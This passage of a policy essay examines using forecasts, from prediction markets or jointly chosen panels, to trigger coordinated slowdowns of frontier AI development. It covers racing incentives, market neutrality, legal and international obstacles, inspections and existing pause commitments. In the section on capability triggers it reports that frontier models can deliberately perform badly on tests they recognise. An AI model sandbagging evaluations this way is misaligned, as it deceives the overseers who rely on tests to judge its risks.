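*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a rival. In the model, safety advances at a steady rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety. Only racing is stable when that risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. A leader that shows restraint pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If its technology is three months of full-speed progress ahead of safety, and safety advances half as fast, safety needs six months to catch up. If the firms are level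 by then, both can continue with the pace of safety research as their speed limit.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Better information about internal models would therefore help sustain an agreement as well as improve forecasts.

Gan adds uncertainty about how much safety research achieves. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the risk below 4.9% a month and to delay progress by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research. With all computing power devoted to safety, the laboratory would need 17.2 months to reduce the danger by that factor. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30), no policy could keep both promises.

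Under one policy, the laboratory spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path while continuing to use its spare computing power for safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose all AI services for the first two years and 13% of the services' value over five years. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, so an agreement should state in advance whether to relax the risk limit or extend the deadline if the research goes badly.

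## Getting rival laboratories and governments to act on it

A laboratory can keep racing after the forecast crosses the threshold, even if it promised not to. Whether it does will depend on how much it trusts the forecast and what consequences it would face for breaking its promise.

### Is a market price neutral?

Traders can profit by correcting a biased price, so in principle rivals can believe the price without trusting each other or the exchange's owners. This is an advantage over a number from a government agency or laboratory. But the exchange still decides which contracts to list, how to word them and when to suspend trading, and only people with access to the market can correct the price.

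The owners of the two largest platforms have interests in AI or in US politics. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, held about 22% of Polymarket in July 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Donald Trump Jr.'s 1789 Capital Leads Polymarket Funding Round*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Donald Trump Jr.'s firm leads $1 billion funding round for Polymarket* (2026) reports that Donald Trump Jr.'s firm, 1789 Capital, planned to invest about $300 million. Trump Jr. has advised both Polymarket and Kalshi, and his father appointed the chair of the CFTC, which regulates both platforms. Trump Jr. says he invests as a private citizen and has no role in the administration.

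*Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (2026) lists CapitalG, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz among Kalshi's investors. CapitalG belongs to Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, and the other two have invested in OpenAI. If Google DeepMind joined an agreement that used Kalshi's price, the agreement would rely on an exchange partly owned by Google DeepMind's parent company.

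There is no evidence that any of these owners has interfered with an AI contract, and a small stake gives little control over daily business. A Chinese laboratory might worry more about the US government, which would be a party to the agreement and also regulate the exchange.

### Who can trade

Polymarket blocks users in the UK, France, Germany, Italy and Russia from its international site. People in Singapore, Taiwan, Poland and Thailand can close existing positions but not open new ones. The French gambling regulator, ANJ, has also blocked the website. Its announcement, *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, lists at least seven other European countries that have restricted or blocked prediction markets. A French official might therefore be unable to open the page that a trigger relied on, though the parties could republish the price elsewhere.

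Kalshi is easier to reach from abroad. *Kalshi raises $300 million in Series D funding at $5B valuation* (2025) reports that Kalshi had expanded to more than 140 countries.

Even a market open to everyone gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose American traders hold 90% of the money in a market and think an event is 30% likely, while everyone else thinks it is 60% likely. If the price is the average belief weighted by wealth, it will be 33 cents. Giving the two groups equal weight would produce 45 cents. A trigger set at 40 cents would fire with equal weighting but not with wealth weighting, and neither weighting is obviously neutral.

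### The legal fight in the United States

American traders could lose access too, because federal and state officials disagree about who regulates these markets. The CFTC claims sole authority over contracts on its exchanges, while many states regard Kalshi's sports contracts as gambling. By June 2026 the CFTC had sued nine states, according to CBS News' *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?*

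Courts have reached opposite conclusions. A federal appeals court sided with Kalshi in April (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*), and another ruled for Nevada in August (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*). 39 states have asked the Supreme Court to take New Jersey's case against Kalshi (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). By 9 November, three appeals courts had split two to one and three petitions were pending at the Supreme Court (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*).

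In late October, a day after the CFTC sued Utah, the state's prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies without waiting for the Supreme Court. Kalshi then paused all betting in Utah, and the state moved to drop the charges. KSL's *Polymarket places restrictions on Utah users* reports that Polymarket soon barred bets there on sports, politics and several other subjects, calling the threat of prosecution a "market emergency".

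The court cases are about sports contracts. A contract on AI research has clearer economic consequences, so it should be easier to defend as a swap, the type of financial contract that federal law covers. But Kalshi's pause in Utah covered every subject, and sports contracts make up most of the exchange's trading. If the states win, Kalshi could shrink or leave much of the country for reasons unrelated to AI. Any agreement that uses a market price should name a substitute in case trading stops just as the parties need the price.

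### Would China accept it?

We can only guess how Chinese officials would treat a price set mostly by Americans. China bans most gambling outside its state lotteries and has banned cryptocurrency trading since 2021, so few people there could legally use a site like Polymarket. Chinese companies rely on some prices set abroad, such as that of Brent crude oil, but a shared trigger could oblige them to stop a training run, which an oil price doesn't. Officials could also object that American traders know little about Chinese laboratories, and that a US company could move the price for a trivial sum.

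A trigger that only American laboratories honoured would achieve little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a US pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The proposal assumes the two governments trust each other so little that each would have to verify the other's compliance itself, including by inspecting its chips. Such governments are unlikely to accept a foreign prediction market's price without verifying it.

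Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers would accept thresholds based on capabilities. Zhipu AI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, promising to define levels of intolerable risk. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for unacceptable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Both documents are voluntary, and neither mentions acting on a market price.

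One compromise would let each government choose its own forecast and require both forecasts to cross the threshold before a slowdown begins. Neither government could then force a slowdown by manipulating a market price, but either could block one. If each forecast would catch a real danger in time in 80% of cases, and their errors were independent, both would catch it in only 64%. Acting when either forecast crosses the threshold would raise that to 96%, but each government could then stop the other's laboratories by manipulating its own forecast.

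### A panel chosen by all sides

A jointly chosen panel of forecasters would avoid most of the objections to ownership and access. Its members could see confidential evidence and answer questions about what would happen without a response.

Hostile governments have agreed to let a shared body rule on their disputes before. The US and Iran created a claims tribunal in 1981, after the hostage crisis. Each government appoints three of its nine members, and those six normally choose the other three. The tribunal has settled thousands of claims. But it judged past events, and Americans who won could collect from an account set aside in advance. Forecasters would be judging events that hadn't happened yet, and they would have no ready way to enforce their conclusion.

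The choice of members affects how well a panel can resist manipulation by the countries that appoint it. Suppose the US and China each name four forecasters and jointly choose three neutral ones, and the official number is the median of all 11 forecasts. If one country's forecasters all say 0% and the other's all say 100%, the median is the middle forecast of the three neutral members. This protects the number when the countries want opposite things. But if both want to avoid a slowdown, all eight of their forecasters may say 0%, which would make the median 0%. Giving neutral members six of the 11 seats would prevent this, because the median could not be lower than the lowest neutral forecast.

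It may be hard to find six people whom both governments consider neutral and who know enough about AI. Members could also come under pressure at home, especially where publishing an unwelcome forecast is risky. Secret ballots would help, although nobody could then score individual members in public. Even so, China seems more likely to accept a panel than an American exchange, and the panel could consult market prices without being bound by them.

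### Seeing a signal and being bound by it

A public forecast doesn't change the reward for racing alone, so in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement also needs inspections and penalties. A penalty of 2 restored the assurance game on the assumption that inspectors would catch every cheat. If they catch only half, the penalty has to be 4.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how much oversight binding limits might require. The proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check how laboratories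 used the chips, and interviews and whistleblowers would help uncover banned research.

These limits would apply whatever the forecasts were. An agreement with a forecast trigger could use the same inspection system but start with looser limits, which would tighten when the forecast crossed a threshold. Inspections would have to begin before the threshold was crossed, because governments can't locate millions of chips in the few weeks between a warning and a slowdown. A party that had already agreed to inspections would also have more reason to believe that the others would comply.

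The proposal acknowledges that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. A forecast that both sides trusted might help create some, but it would also be useful to start with something less demanding.

### Adding a forecast to coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers a simpler scheme that relies on tests of dangerous capabilities. It has five steps:

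1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models.
2. A developer whose model fails stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
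5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The paper describes four versions of the scheme. The last column of the table adds what a forecast could contribute to each.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Possible use of a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Gives the public a clear moment to apply pressure |
| Joint agreement | A promise among developers | Starts all the pauses on the same day |
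| Shared auditor | Developers agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | Tells the auditor when to test more often |
| Legal requirement | The law | Lets a regulator require tests before a failure |

In the original scheme, a developer whose model fails a test pauses first and tells its competitors, directly or through a third party, so it has a reason to test gently or keep quiet. A public forecast would remove this disadvantage because everyone would see the warning at once. But a forecast of faster AI research would not identify a model and a dangerous ability, as a failed test does, so other developers would not know even roughly what to stop unless the agreement defined the restricted work in advance.

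Antitrust law is another obstacle. Competitors that agree to delay products may be breaking it, and tying the delay to a public forecast wouldn't necessarily make the agreement legal. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that using a third party to notify developers could ease some of these concerns. A law requiring the pause would carry less antitrust risk for the companies, but it would bind only those under its jurisdiction.

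The scheme also requires participants to keep the weights of their frontier models private, since nobody can withdraw a model that others have downloaded. This would be a large concession for DeepSeek and other Chinese companies that publish their weights.

In a survey of 51 experts cited in the paper, 93% thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but the hardest part is deciding what counts as "sufficiently dangerous", and neither the survey statement nor the paper sets a threshold.

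### Adding a forecast to an early warning system

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes monitoring the AI systems that laboratories use internally the way regulators monitor banks. Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators have watched for risks building up across the whole banking system as well as at single banks. Internal use is a good place to look for research acceleration, because laboratories often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

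The system has two layers. In the first, laboratory staff, outside testers and government evaluators report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and alignment failures. A government coordinator sends each report to a specialist group with a prepared plan, such as cutting off a model's network access. The groups would be independent of the laboratory that sent the report.

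The second layer measures how much protection each model needs. One measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system so far. A model with an autonomy of 1 and a reach of 0.1 has a score equal to a tenth of its training compute.

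Another measure counts hours of expert testing, adjusted for the testers' independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers count as 200 if they use only the public interface, while 300 hours count as 300 if they have full access to the model. A third score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Models that could do more damage or that behave less consistently face stricter controls, such as more audits or slower deployment.

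A forecast would fit best alongside Mehta's proposed Capability Surge Index, which combines the growth rate of total compute-at-risk at major laboratories with test results and trends on agent benchmarks. When the index rises, the coordinator must respond publicly but can decide how far to tighten controls.

The growth measure uses past data, so it can be slow to register a change. Suppose total compute-at-risk has been doubling every 12 months and suddenly starts doubling every six. If the index measures growth over the past six months, it will show only a third of the change after two months and all of it after six. With a good forecast, the coordinator could learn of the change sooner.

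Mehta's scaling of autonomy also hides increases shared by every laboratory. Each laboratory is scored relative to the leader, so if all their systems become twice as autonomous, the total doesn't rise. The test results and benchmarks should show some of this increase, but a direct forecast of research acceleration would be a useful addition.

Giving the coordinator discretion would make the scheme easier for governments to accept, but it would give rivals less assurance than an automatic rule. Bank regulators have similar discretion over an extra capital requirement meant for credit booms. The US Federal Reserve adopted its version in 2016 and had not raised it above zero by 2025. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because US credit was rarely growing fast enough to justify an increase.

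Mehta presents the scheme as a voluntary pilot, and the US agencies that would run it have no power to demand reports. Other countries would have their own coordinators and recognise each other's work, much as national regulators apply the Basel banking standards. China has been a member of the Basel Committee since 2009, so it already helps set common rules that each country enforces itself.

### Waiting for a demonstrated ability

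Holden Karnofsky argues for capability triggers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A laboratory would commit in advance to have particular safeguards in place if a model gained a particular ability, and to delay work if the safeguards weren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the laboratory would have to ensure that users could not easily get that help.

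People who disagree about the probability of a dangerous ability can still agree on what to do if it appears. Someone who expects it next year and someone who thinks it impossible can both sign such a commitment, because the sceptic expects never to have to act on it. A forecast trigger doesn't have this advantage, since the sceptic would resent having to act on a forecast they think is wrong.

Capability tests are also easier for rivals to check than forecasts. American and Chinese evaluators could run the same test on the same model and compare results, but they can't rerun a forecast of an event that happens only once. For a government deciding whether to restrict its own companies, this is probably the best argument for a capability trigger.

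The reply is that by the time an ability is demonstrated, it may be too late to act, especially if the ability lets AI speed up its own development. Models may also hide what they can do. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately perform badly on tests they recognise.

Testing for an earlier ability gives more time, but choosing how much earlier requires a forecast. Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a working month, and safeguards take eight months to prepare. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the trigger should be two doublings earlier, at 40 hours. If the length then starts doubling every two months, the same trigger gives only four months' warning.

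Even a capability trigger depends on an estimate of the speed of progress. Rivals could use a public forecast to set the safety margin and decide when evaluators should test more often, but start the burdensome restrictions based on a test result that both sides could repeat. This would reduce the harm from a false forecast, but a slowdown would still depend on a test that might come late.

### How Anthropic's commitments have fared

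Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company has followed through on less demanding commitments. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It released the model the same day, so the precaution didn't require a long delay.

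In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. His explanation fits the assurance game, in which a laboratory slows only if it expects others to do the same. Critics could also reasonably answer that a promise dropped when it becomes hard to keep was never much of a constraint.

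Other companies' policies have similar exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Laboratories could then relax their rules one after another, each citing the one before.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. This is closer to a forecast trigger. Anthropic's policy counts either observed or expected acceleration, so a leading laboratory was willing to apply a safety rule before observing the full effect. However, Anthropic made the forecast itself and chose when to announce it.

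Using an outside forecast as the trigger could take that choice of timing away from the company, and it would give rivals the same starting date. But it would not have saved the promise to pause, because other laboratories had not made a matching promise.

The parties could make their promises conditional on each other. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. A pause agreement could likewise take effect only once laboratories with, say, 90% of the computing power used for frontier training had signed. The first to sign would then give up nothing until enough others had joined. The agreement would still need a way to stop members from leaving when the forecast approached the threshold, such as a notice period longer than the planned pause.

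### Forecasting how governments will respond

Forecasters can also estimate what governments will do after a warning, but the evidence is limited. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a two-day workshop on how policies might change AI risk. About 20 forecasters and experts considered four possible worlds in 2030 and answered questions about government policies and cooperation among laboratories. On average, only five or six forecasters answered each question, and Metaculus described the results as having "low to moderate resilience".

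Workshop participants estimated, for example, how hardware policies would affect the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The two estimates were 51% and 68%. So few people answered that one or two of them changing their minds could account for much of the difference.

In one group's story about how a lasting pause might begin, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries. The scandal leads to calls for international action, and the US proposes a treaty limiting large training runs. China resists at first but agrees in return for access to AI chips. The governments act after visible harm, though they could have acted on forecasts years earlier.

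In the story, China is at least five years behind and has not trained a model as good as GPT-4. Actual Chinese laboratories caught up much faster, which would make an offer of chips less persuasive. The participants wrote the story as an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how a plan for international cooperation can depend on a technological lead that disappears before anyone negotiates.

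### How officials use forecasts

Even an accurate forecast may not lead to a decision. The US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz later studied why it had not become a regular part of intelligence analysis and found that bureaucratic obstacles were a large part of the reason.

The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, has tried to make forecasts easier for officials to use. It published forecasts for five AI scenarios and asked people to turn them into advice for a named political leader, using a four-page template. The 29 entries covered subjects such as autonomous weapons and a crash in the AI chip market. Judges with experience in government and security graded the entries. The organisers planned to take the best ones to decision-makers, but have not reported that any official acted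 on one.

The competition was a response to how little time officials have. Its organiser describes an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. Normally, someone has to notice a warning, pass it to senior staff and draw up a list of options before a leader chooses one. Drafting the advice or even the legislation beforehand could shorten this process.

A forecast trigger takes that idea further because the parties choose the response before the warning arrives. A government would need to pass the necessary law, name the official who confirms that the forecast has crossed the threshold, and prepare the orders to laboratories in advance. Without those steps, a price above the threshold would only add to what the official has to read in 15 minutes.
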